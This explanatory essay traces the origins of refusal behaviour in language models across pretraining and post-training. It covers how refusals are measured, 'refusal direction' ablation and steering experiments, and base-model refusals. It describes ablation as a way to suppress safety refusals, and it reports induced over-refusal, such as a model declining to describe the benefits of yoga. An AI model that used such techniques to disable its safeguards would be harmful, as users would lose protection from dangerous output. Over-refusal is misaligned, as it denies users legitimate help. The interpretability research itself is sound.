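# Where refusal behavior comes from in language-model training pipelines

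## Training stages, refusals and how both are measured

A refusal is an answer in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. A chat assistant asked to help with a burglary will typically apologize, say that it cannot assist, and perhaps offer something else. Most widely used assistants refuse some requests, although they began as models trained to predict text, a task with no obvious connection to refusing. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through several further rounds of training, each with its own data and measure of success. Refusals could come from any of these rounds. Knowing which one matters to anyone who retrains a model for a new purpose, since retraining may disturb whatever the refusals depend on.

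### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word usually takes several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next one. Each new token therefore depends on all the text before it, including the opening words of the answer.

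In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Accurate prediction is the only objective, so pretraining treats the apologies, crime novels, safety leaflets and chemistry textbooks in that text alike. The model at the end of this stage is called a base model.

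All training after pretraining is called post-training. Commercial laboratories publish little about theirs. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) give one of the fullest public accounts in *Tülu 3*, and they released their data, their code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after every stage. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied three kinds of training in turn.

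Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, comes first. People or other models write example answers to example prompts, and the model learns to reproduce them. For one prompt $x$ with an example answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss that training tries to lower is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If the example answer begins with "I" and the model assigns "I" a probability of 0.02, that token adds 3.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.1. SFT therefore trains the model to imitate the example answers, and it teaches refusal only through the examples that are refusals. Developers usually include such examples deliberately,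 as safety data that pairs harmful requests with refusals and often also pairs similar but harmless requests with ordinary answers.

Lambert and colleagues sum the loss over tokens, which gives every token equal weight, so a 20-token refusal has a twenty-fifth of the weight of a 500-token solution to a math problem. Averaging the loss within each example first would give the two equal weight.

Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The older method trains a separate reward model to predict which answer a judge would prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score that the reward model assigns. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and works on the pairs themselves:

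$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT checkpoint. $\beta$ sets the weight given to departures from the reference copy, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

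The DPO loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' ratios, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, the loss starts at 0.69, when both ratios equal 1. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a quarter, the loss falls to 0.12. It falls to the same value if the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected one's drops to a sixteenth. A refusal can therefore be the chosen answer in every one of its pairs and still become less likely in absolute terms.

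The judge determines which answer in a preference pair is marked as chosen. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected four answers per prompt from a pool of models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating became the chosen one. GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness, so a refusal could be chosen only if it scored well on the other four criteria.

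The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a short program tests it, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. The reward $v(x,y)$ is 10 if the answer passes and 0 if it does not. Training maximizes the average of

$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

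where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the checkpoint that entered the stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The roughly 30,000 prompts that Lambert and colleagues used here were math problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The reward has no term for refusing, in either direction.

### Recognizing harm, declining, and failing to help

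When people say a model "won't help" with something, they can mean three different things, and experiments on refusal go wrong when researchers conflate them.

Recognition means that the model's internal state differs depending on whether the request is harmful. A model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it, because declining is defined by the text the model produces. A model can also fail to answer usefully without declining, because it is confused, lacks the ability, or has changed the subject.

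Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give good examples of this last kind, all from models whose refusals they had experimentally suppressed. One such model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, said it was happy to help and then explained that the Earth is round. Another met a request for dangerous instructions with a harmless mixture of kitchen ingredients. Neither declined, and neither gave the user what the request was after. Base models fail in a plainer way. A base model that receives a question is likely to write another question, since nothing has yet taught it that an answer should follow. Counting that as a refusal would be a mistake, and so would counting it as compliance. (Some base models do decline in so many words, which is a separate matter.)

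The distinction between harmful content and refusal also matters for harmless requests. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "How to kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a running computer program. A correct answer and a reply that declines to discuss acts of violence are both harmless text, so a detector that looks only for harmful content cannot distinguish them. Yet the second reply is a clear case of over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

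### Two ways of counting refusals

A model's refusal rate is the share of prompts in a set that it declines to answer. To compute it over hundreds of prompts, researchers need an automatic way to decide which responses count as refusals.

The simpler way is to search answers for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot", and counted an answer as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere. This catches the formulaic refusals that many models produce but misses refusals in unusual wording. It also counts some answers that aren't refusals. One of their models opened with "I cannot" and then supplied the harmful material. A letter of apology written at the user's request would also be counted as a refusal if it contained "I'm sorry".

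The alternative is a classifier, a second model trained to label answers. WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues trained on about 87,000 examples, reads a prompt and its answer and separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. They compared several detectors on answers to deliberately tricky prompts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that really are refusals with the share of real refusals that the detector flags (100 is perfect). A phrase list scored 71.0, WildGuard 92.8, and GPT-4 with a suitable prompt 98.1. They also tried labeling every harmless answer a refusal and every harmful one compliance. With Llama Guard 2, a harm detector from Meta, this shortcut scored 85.0 on harmful prompts but only 64.1 once harmless prompts were included, because it hides the difference between refusing a harmless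 prompt, such as the Python question, and answering it.

Classifiers also make mistakes. When Rao and colleagues examined the errors of an early version, most of the difficult categories were answers that complied but added caveats and warnings, so they added training examples of that type. Part of the difficulty is that people don't always agree on what counts as a refusal. Three human annotators labeling the same answers reached an agreement of 0.72 on refusal, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on whether a prompt was harmful (0.55) or an answer was harmful (0.50).

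Tülu 3's safety evaluation may also not be fully independent of its training. WildGuard serves as the judge in that evaluation, and prompts from WildGuard's companion dataset were part of the training data. Lambert and colleagues removed training prompts that overlapped with the test sets. This rules out memorized test questions, but a model may still have learned a style of refusing that WildGuard detects easily.

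Both methods sort responses into refusal and compliance, with no third category for useless answers. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) uses WildGuard and defines compliance as one minus the refusal rate. Useless answers therefore count as compliance, and they are probably common in languages that a model handles poorly. A second score for the content of the answer corrects this, and Arditi and colleagues report one alongside their phrase count.

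Some studies save time by measuring refusal without generating an answer. They add up the probabilities that the model assigns, for its first token, to the words that usually open its refusals. For one small model from Google's Gemma family, Arditi and colleagues found that the single token "I" was enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) picks these tokens separately for each language. This method works because refusals depend heavily on their first few words. It suits chat models that open their refusals in fixed ways much better than base models, which have no standard opening.

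A refusal rate also means little without the prompts behind it. Five test sets recur in the experiments on where refusals come from:

- AdvBench, from 2023, is a collection of about 500 bluntly worded harmful instructions.
- JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, harassment, malware and privacy.
- StrongREJECT, from 2024, combines about 300 forbidden requests with an automatic grader that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, so that an answer can earn a low mark without being a refusal.
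- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, together with 200 that really are unsafe.
- OR-Bench tests over-refusal on a larger scale, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful and a harder subset of roughly 1,000.

XSTest results need careful reading because Lambert and colleagues, among others, report a single accuracy across its safe and unsafe prompts. A model that refused everything would score 44 percent, and one that answered everything would score 56 percent. A small change in overall accuracy can therefore result from larger, opposite changes on the two sets of prompts.

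### The refusal direction

Unlike detectors, which are applied to the text a model writes, other methods examine what happens inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long, and updates that list at each layer. Researchers call the list an activation. It is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space.

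The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

$H$ is a set of harmful prompts and $N$ a set of harmless ones, $|H|$ and $|N|$ are their sizes, and $h(x)$ is the activation on prompt $x$ at one chosen layer and token position. A difference of averages can be computed for any two sets of prompts, so it should be called a "refusal direction" only if it also controls refusal. One test is ablation, which removes the direction from the model's activations. If refusals disappear, they depended on it. Steering adds the direction instead, and if the model then refuses harmless prompts, the direction is enough to produce refusals.

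Two dimensions suffice to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two harmful prompts, A and B, have the activations (10, 5) and (2, 11), and two harmless ones, C and D, have (7, 1) and (−1, 7). The harmful average is (6, 8), the harmless average is (3, 4), and so $r = (3, 4)$. Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The amount of an activation that lies along this direction is the dot product $\hat r \cdot h$, which for A is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Ablation subtracts exactly that amount:

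$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

For A this gives (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3). Steering adds $r$ to the activation, $h' = h + r$, which takes C from (7, 1) to (10, 5).

| Prompt | Activation | Amount along the direction | After ablation | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmful | (10, 5) | 10 | (4, −3) | |
| B, harmful | (2, 11) | 10 | (−4, 3) | |
| C, harmless | (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) | (10, 5) |
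| D, harmless | (−1, 7) | 5 | (−4, 3) | (2, 11) |

This toy model declines a request whenever the amount along the direction exceeds 7.5. Without intervention, it declines A and B and answers C and D. Ablation reduces all four amounts to zero, so the model answers all four. Steering raises C and D from 5 to 10, so the model declines them. Ablation also makes A coincide with C, and B with D, but leaves the two pairs as far apart as before. If A and C are about computers and B and D are about money, ablation preserves the topic and removes only the difference between harmful and harmless. Real activations are much messier, but the hope behind the method is that they behave roughly like this.

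In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, across 13 open chat models from five families with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages at each layer and token position as a candidate vector. They then compared the candidates on held-out prompts and kept one per model. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all 100 JailbreakBench instructions. Ablating the vector sharply reduced these refusals, while adding it made the models refuse ordinary requests. For example, one version of Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

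Their figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 show why the content of an answer needs its own score. Ablation cut the share of answers with a refusal phrase from 95 percent to 1 percent. The share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe fell less, from 97 percent to 15 percent. So at least 14 percent of the answers after ablation had no refusal phrase but were still classified as safe.

The effect was fairly specific to refusing. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests mostly stayed within about a point, though scores on a test of truthfulness that touches on conspiracy theories and stereotypes fell in every model. An ablated model would still repeat a refusal sentence when asked to, so ablation did not simply block certain words. Arditi and colleagues searched for a vector that controls refusal, so their result shows that such a vector exists but not what it represents. They acknowledge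 this and suggest that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

The method is still used on newer models, though its definition has changed. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which works with Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, subtracts the average over prompts that the model *answered* from the average over prompts that it *refused*. The two definitions agree for a model that refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one, but they differ when a model answers some harmful prompts or refuses some harmless ones.

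### Harmfulness and refusal come apart, and refusal has more than one direction

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the user's text to show that the assistant's turn has begun. Zhao and colleagues read the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last marker token. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, in which it accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, activations for the accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last marker, they were closer to those for other accepted requests. Activations for the refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless requests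 at the first position and to those for other refused requests at the second. The first position seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse it.

A direction computed at the earlier position is quite different from the refusal direction. In a talk, Zhao and colleagues reported that the cosine between them is only about 0.1 for Llama 2, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Yet steering along either one makes models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and instructed the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

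For a request to make a cake, the model normally replies "No", which taken literally means that the request is harmless. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". Taken alone, the second result proves little, because a vector with no effect would also leave the reply unchanged. The result for a harmful request is more informative. Zhao and colleagues show that steering along the refusal direction then changes the reply from its normal "Certainly" to "No", which would be expected of a vector that promotes negative-sounding words but not of one that represents danger.

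On that reading, the refusal direction is shallower than its name suggests. A reader commenting on the team's post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that replying "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional label, and that the direction may work by eliciting refusal words directly. They left open whether models also represent declining in general, apart from those words.

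Zhao and colleagues also took models that refuse harmful instructions and fine-tuned them to accept those instructions. The models stopped refusing, but their internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed. Training can therefore separate recognizing harm from refusing, so the two could conceivably come from different training stages. The experiments covered only chat models, so they cannot show whether the base model already recognized harm.

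Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also challenge the idea of a single refusal direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance. Some were safety refusals, covering requests such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others had nothing to do with harm and covered incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. The cosine between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, so they are related but clearly distinct. The directions for the safety categories were closer to one another than to the rest.

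Steering nonetheless had much the same effect on refusal rates whichever direction they used. On a balanced set of 200 prompts, half of which the unsteered model refused, strong steering pushed refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts toward 100 percent. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals that dwelt on not being human, while the direction from incomplete questions produced curt expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues describe this common effect as one shared control knob, but their own figures show that the direction for incomplete questions barely changed the refusal rate of the Qwen model they tested.

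The directions differed more under ablation. On prompts drawn from all the categories, removing the general safety direction eliminated only 2 to 14 percent of refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories eliminated 70 to 87 percent. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with more specialized parts around it. Using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into a small number of recurring features, they found a core of shared features and a long tail of features specific to one style or subject.

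The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the near-total effect reported in 2024, especially since one of the three models is the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The prompts, the detector and the number of examples used to find each direction all differ, and it is unclear which difference matters most. Joad and colleagues also say in the text of the same paper that ablating the safety direction made refusals collapse on the safety categories, which fits the 2024 result better than it fits their own pooled figures. The safest reading is that one direction can control most refusals of plainly harmful requests, but that a model's refusals as a whole involve several. A refusal direction found at some stage of training is therefore evidence about the origin of the kind of refusal used to find it, and perhaps not of other kinds.

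### Three candidate origins

Refusals could come from pretraining, from the safety examples in SFT, or from preference optimization, and each view makes different predictions. The first view is that a base model has already learned from ordinary text which requests are harmful and that people turn them down, and later training only gets the model to act on this knowledge. The second is that the model declines because it was trained to copy thousands of refusals. The third is that copying produces at most a weak habit, which becomes reliable through training on comparisons of better and worse answers.

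| Candidate origin | Base models | SFT without the safety data | Successive checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and decline some of the harmful ones | Much of the refusing remains | Refusals appear early, and later stages change them modestly |
| Safety examples in SFT | Rarely decline, whatever they recognize | The refusal rate collapses | A jump at the SFT checkpoint |
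| Preference optimization | Rarely decline | Little difference in the final model, provided the preference pairs favor refusals | A jump between the SFT checkpoint and the next one |

The three kinds of evidence differ in strength. A series of checkpoints shows when refusals appear, but not why. SFT teaches the conversation format, the assistant role and refusal all at once, so a jump in refusals at that checkpoint could come from any of them. Removing the safety data while keeping the rest of the mixture is a better test, because the model still learns to answer questions. Results on base models are the easiest to misread, because these models often neither answer a question nor refuse it.

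Mixtures of the three are also possible, and the separation that Zhao and colleagues found makes one of them plausible. Pretraining might teach the model to recognize harm, while the safety examples teach it only to link that recognition to a refusal. A base model would then distinguish harmful requests internally but answer them anyway, and removing the safety data would eliminate refusals but leave the recognition intact. Distinguishing this mixture from the pure safety-example view would require measurements inside the model, because refusal rates alone could not separate the two.

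Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models in their 2024 experiments and list six of them, from the Qwen and Yi families, as aligned by fine-tuning without preference optimization. Those six also refused harmful requests, and a single direction controlled refusals in each of the 13 models. Preference optimization is therefore not necessary for refusal, though it may still strengthen or weaken refusals learned at an earlier stage. RLVR is not in the table because its reward does not account for refusals, so any change in the refusal rate during that stage is a side effect of training for correct answers.

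## Base models that refuse before any fine-tuning

If pretraining alone can produce refusals, a base model should decline some harmful requests before anyone has trained it to be an assistant. In September 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tested three base models, which declined about half of the harmful requests they received. They were testing an assumption Arditi and colleagues had made that June, that base models don't yet follow instructions and don't refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues had independently recorded refusals from two other base models. Whether this means models learn to refuse in pretraining depends on what text the three models had seen and how much of the refusing was due to the prompt.

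### Three base models and their chat versions

Kissane and colleagues compared each base model with a chat model made from it. They paired Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B with its Chat version, Google's Gemma 2 9B with its instruction-tuned version, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, from early 2023, with Vicuna 7B v1.1.

Kissane and colleagues gave the models the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each model gives one fixed answer per prompt. An answer counted as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase. They expected this count to miss some of the base models' refusals, and they also read through answers themselves.

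A base model needs some sign that the text is a conversation, or it may continue the user's question. Qwen's base model worked with the markers its chat version uses, so both versions received the same format. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given the official chat format, so Kissane and colleagues changed the second speaker's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the labels. For LLaMA 1, they used plain labels for the user and the assistant. Vicuna's usual prompt also opens with two sentences that introduce a chat between a user and an AI assistant and describe the assistant as helpful and polite. They left these sentences out because they might have influenced the base model's responses.

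On average, the base models refused 48 percent of the harmful requests and 3 percent of the harmless ones, while the chat models refused 90 percent and 3 percent. The base models were refusing selectively, since a model that produced apologies at random would have refused both kinds of request equally often. Fine-tuning seems to have roughly doubled an existing tendency to refuse harmful requests.

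### Adding and removing the refusal direction

Similar refusal rates could still come from different internal processes. To compare these processes, Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute refusal directions separately for each base model and each chat model. They could then apply a direction found in one model to the other.

Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations, raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent in all three base models. It also made them refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. The direction could come from the base model or from its chat version. Almost every answer was worded somewhat differently depending on which direction was used, but the differences were small in Qwen and Gemma.

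A successful steering test shows that the base model's later layers can turn the added vector into a refusal, but not that the model would produce a similar vector on its own when given a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words directly. If so, the test is even weaker evidence that the model would produce such a vector itself, since presumably any model trained on enough English could be pushed toward those words.

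Ablation is the better test because it starts from refusals that the base model produces on its own. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated those refusals, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. The base and chat versions therefore seem to refuse in much the same way, and Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism.

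In LLaMA 1, by contrast, ablation hardly changed how often the base model refused. In Vicuna, ablating the direction computed from Vicuna's own activations suppressed refusals, but ablating the one from LLaMA 1 did not. Chat training seems to have given Vicuna a way of refusing that LLaMA 1 lacked, although LLaMA 1 already refused about half of the harmful requests.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same combination of results in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. The base model refused 21 percent of 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 1 percent of 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca. Adding the model's own refusal direction raised refusals of harmless prompts to 59 percent, but ablating that direction only lowered refusals of harmful prompts to 17 percent. The direction could produce refusals in this model, but most of the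 model's refusals without intervention did not depend on that direction.

### Incompetent refusals

The style of the refusals may help explain why ablation failed in LLaMA 1. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long, moralizing ones. When Kissane and colleagues steered LLaMA 1 with its own direction, it often declined by saying that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, which they called an "incompetent refusal".

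Such answers are hard to classify. They are refusals by the usual definition, because they decline the request, but they don't indicate that the model objects to it. The list of refusal phrases that Du and colleagues used includes "I am not able to" and "I don't", so an answer beginning "I don't know how" would count the same as one that cites the law. In their test, the base model rarely used any of the listed phrases on harmless prompts, so it used them selectively. One possible reason is that most people asked how to build a weapon don't know how. A model that had learned only this pattern would refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones without having learned that the harmful ones are wrong.

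Incompetent refusals may also have their own direction. Kissane and colleagues suggested this to explain why removing the usual direction had so little effect, and proposed computing the direction from different examples. Joad and colleagues have since found separate directions in chat models for safety refusals and for refusals of requests beyond a model's abilities. Removing the safety direction left most of the other refusals in place. Nobody has yet reported the same measurement for LLaMA 1, but its results are what we would expect if most of its refusals were of the second kind.

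Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 because all of its web text predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Users soon began posting ChatGPT's answers online, so a base model trained on later web pages could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals. Its behavior would then come indirectly from ChatGPT's fine-tuning. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) dates LLaMA 1's snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to between 2017 and 2020. ChatGPT's answers therefore cannot account for LLaMA 1's refusals.

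Ordinary writing contains many phrases that could appear in an incompetent refusal. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted phrases in several training corpora, including the Pile, a public collection of about 383 billion tokens assembled before assistant transcripts were common. In the Pile, "I don't have time" occurs about 226 times per billion tokens (roughly 87,000 times in total), and "I don't have access" about 72 times per billion (roughly 28,000 in total). "As an AI language model" does not occur at all. After the experiment, Conmy's best guess was that base models refuse so often because people online constantly say that they can't help and don't know how. Šekrst did not count those exact words, and many of the phrases in the Pile will have nothing to do with refusing a request, but the counts make the guess plausible.

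The evidence that ChatGPT's text teaches models to refuse like an assistant is weaker than the evidence that human text teaches them to claim inability. LLaMA 1 is an older and less capable model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledged that this could explain the difference. Llama 3.1 came out well after ChatGPT, yet ablation worked as poorly in its base version as in LLaMA 1, so the absence of ChatGPT text cannot be the only reason a base model's refusals survive ablation.

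### What counts as ordinary pretraining text

Readers who replied to the results questioned whether Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, the generation after Qwen 1.5, states that Qwen models generated some of the pretraining text. It also states that the developers mixed instruction data into pretraining, as they had for previous Qwen models. The Qwen 1.5 base model had therefore probably seen many instructions with answers, which would also explain why it handled the chat format so easily.

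One reply defended the label, arguing that such a model still learns only by predicting the next token and that it should not matter much whether the instruction data come early or late. That is a fair point about the training method, but the disagreement is over what "learned in pretraining" means. Qwen's refusals qualify if the phrase means learned before the official fine-tuning stage. They are not clear evidence that a model can pick up refusal from text that people wrote for other purposes, because a refusal in Qwen's instruction data would teach it much as a safety example in SFT does. Kissane and colleagues accepted this and added the lack of information about Qwen's and Gemma's data to their list of limitations.

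The objection to Gemma was that filtering pretraining data could make a model refuse more often without adding any refusals to the data. Google reports that it removed text from Gemma 2's pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. Suppose someone asks how to break into a house on ten pages of a corpus, and the reply is instructions on six pages and a refusal on four. Deleting the six pages with instructions raises the share of refusals from 40 to 100 percent. The commenter who proposed this explanation later withdrew the comment because of LLaMA 1's refusals, but still thought that filtering and ChatGPT text together might explain much of why newer base models refuse so fluently.

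An experiment with documented data gives some reason to doubt that filtering is enough. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored a web corpus for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning, including safety examples, followed by training on math problems. After this, harmful prompts succeeded 38.8 percent of the time on the model pretrained on the raw data and slightly more often, 43.8 percent, on the one pretrained only on the safest text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never encountered unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. Because they tested the models after two further stages of training, the result can't rule out an effect of filtering on the base model's own refusals.

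Maini and colleagues also tested the effect of plentiful refusals in pretraining data. They turned the most harmful web pages into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and explains why, often replacing the speakers' labels with personal names or occupations. Adding these dialogues to a corpus that already included safer rewrites of moderately harmful pages lowered the success rate from 33.6 to 25.1 percent. This shows that refusals in pretraining text can affect a model's behavior much later. However, the dialogues were far more concentrated than anything a web crawl would supply by accident, so the next question is how much assistant text ordinary crawls contain.

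### Assistant text on the web since 2022

Rough measurements show a clear rise in ChatGPT-like text on the web after ChatGPT's release. Researchers working on Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a large web dataset published in 2024, tracked how often seven expressions typical of ChatGPT, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model", appeared in successive Common Crawl snapshots. Their frequency stayed roughly constant until a crawl from spring 2023 and then climbed steeply. People use most of these expressions too, so the change in frequency is more informative than the frequency itself.

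In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied AI-text detectors to 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by using pages from before 2022. The share of pages with text that a language model had written or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24 percent in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was higher in English than in other languages and lower on government and university sites. A developer who trains on recent crawls without special filtering will therefore struggle to get data that can serve as a control, as LLaMA 1's could.

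That quarter of web pages includes text such as product descriptions polished by a chatbot, which teach a model nothing about refusing. Šekrst's phrase counts are more relevant to refusal. In Dolma v1.7, a more recent public corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens that does contain assistant transcripts, "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the data used for Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it appears about 2,664 times per billion, nearly ten thousand times as often. Given the size of each dataset, that works out to roughly 700 occurrences in all of Dolma and 1,700 in the SFT data, which is about four thousand times smaller.

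| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Tülu 3 SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 |

*Occurrences per billion tokens, as counted by Šekrst.*

The phrases in the first two rows often introduce a refusal, but they also introduce statements about feelings or opinions, so even these counts are a proxy for refusals. None of the three measurements counts refusals of harmful requests. Dolma's low figure also may not apply to the data used to train Qwen or Gemma, which is undisclosed.

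Seven hundred occurrences may still be enough to teach a model how chatbots talk. Šekrst used questions about consciousness and inner life to sample text from base checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model whose data resemble Dolma. The base model described itself as an AI 765 times, 74 percent of them in response to prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. When the same questions appeared on their own, it did so in only 0.8 percent of its continuations. The model had learned how chatbots talk, but it mostly talked that way when the prompt introduced a chatbot. Labeling a speaker "assistant", as Kissane and colleagues did, could have a similar effect.

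### Known data and the effect of the prompt

Someone replying to the 2024 experiment suggested testing Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. Kissane and colleagues tried the 12-billion-parameter version with plain labels for the user and the assistant. It refused 13 percent of harmful requests, and many of its other answers were nonsense. They then added the opening description from Vicuna's prompt, which presents the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite and does not mention refusing. With this addition, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming it lacked the ability to help.

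| Base model | Pretraining data | Prompt | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1 (average) | Only LLaMA 1's known to predate ChatGPT | Labels for user and assistant | 48% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not public | Labels for user and assistant | 21% | 1% |
| Pythia 12B | Public (the Pile) | Labels for user and assistant | 13% | Not reported |
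| Pythia 12B | Public (the Pile) | Labels and a description of the assistant | 100% | Not reported |

Pythia provides the clearest evidence that a model can learn to refuse from text written before chatbots, because anyone can search its training data, the Pile, and confirm that the best-known stock phrase of AI assistants is absent. It is also the clearest example of how much a base model's refusal rate can depend on the prompt, since adding two sentences of scene-setting raised the rate from 13 to 100 percent. Without a refusal rate for harmless requests, we can't tell whether the longer prompt made Pythia more sensitive to harm or made it refuse everything.

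Greedy decoding can exaggerate such swings. If a model gives the opening of a refusal a probability of 0.30 and the opening of a compliant answer 0.32, greedy decoding selects the compliant answer. A slight change in the prompt that reverses the two numbers produces a refusal instead. When many requests are this close, a small shift in the probabilities can greatly change the number of refusals. Sampling several answers to each request would show how strong the tendency to refuse is and make base models easier to compare.

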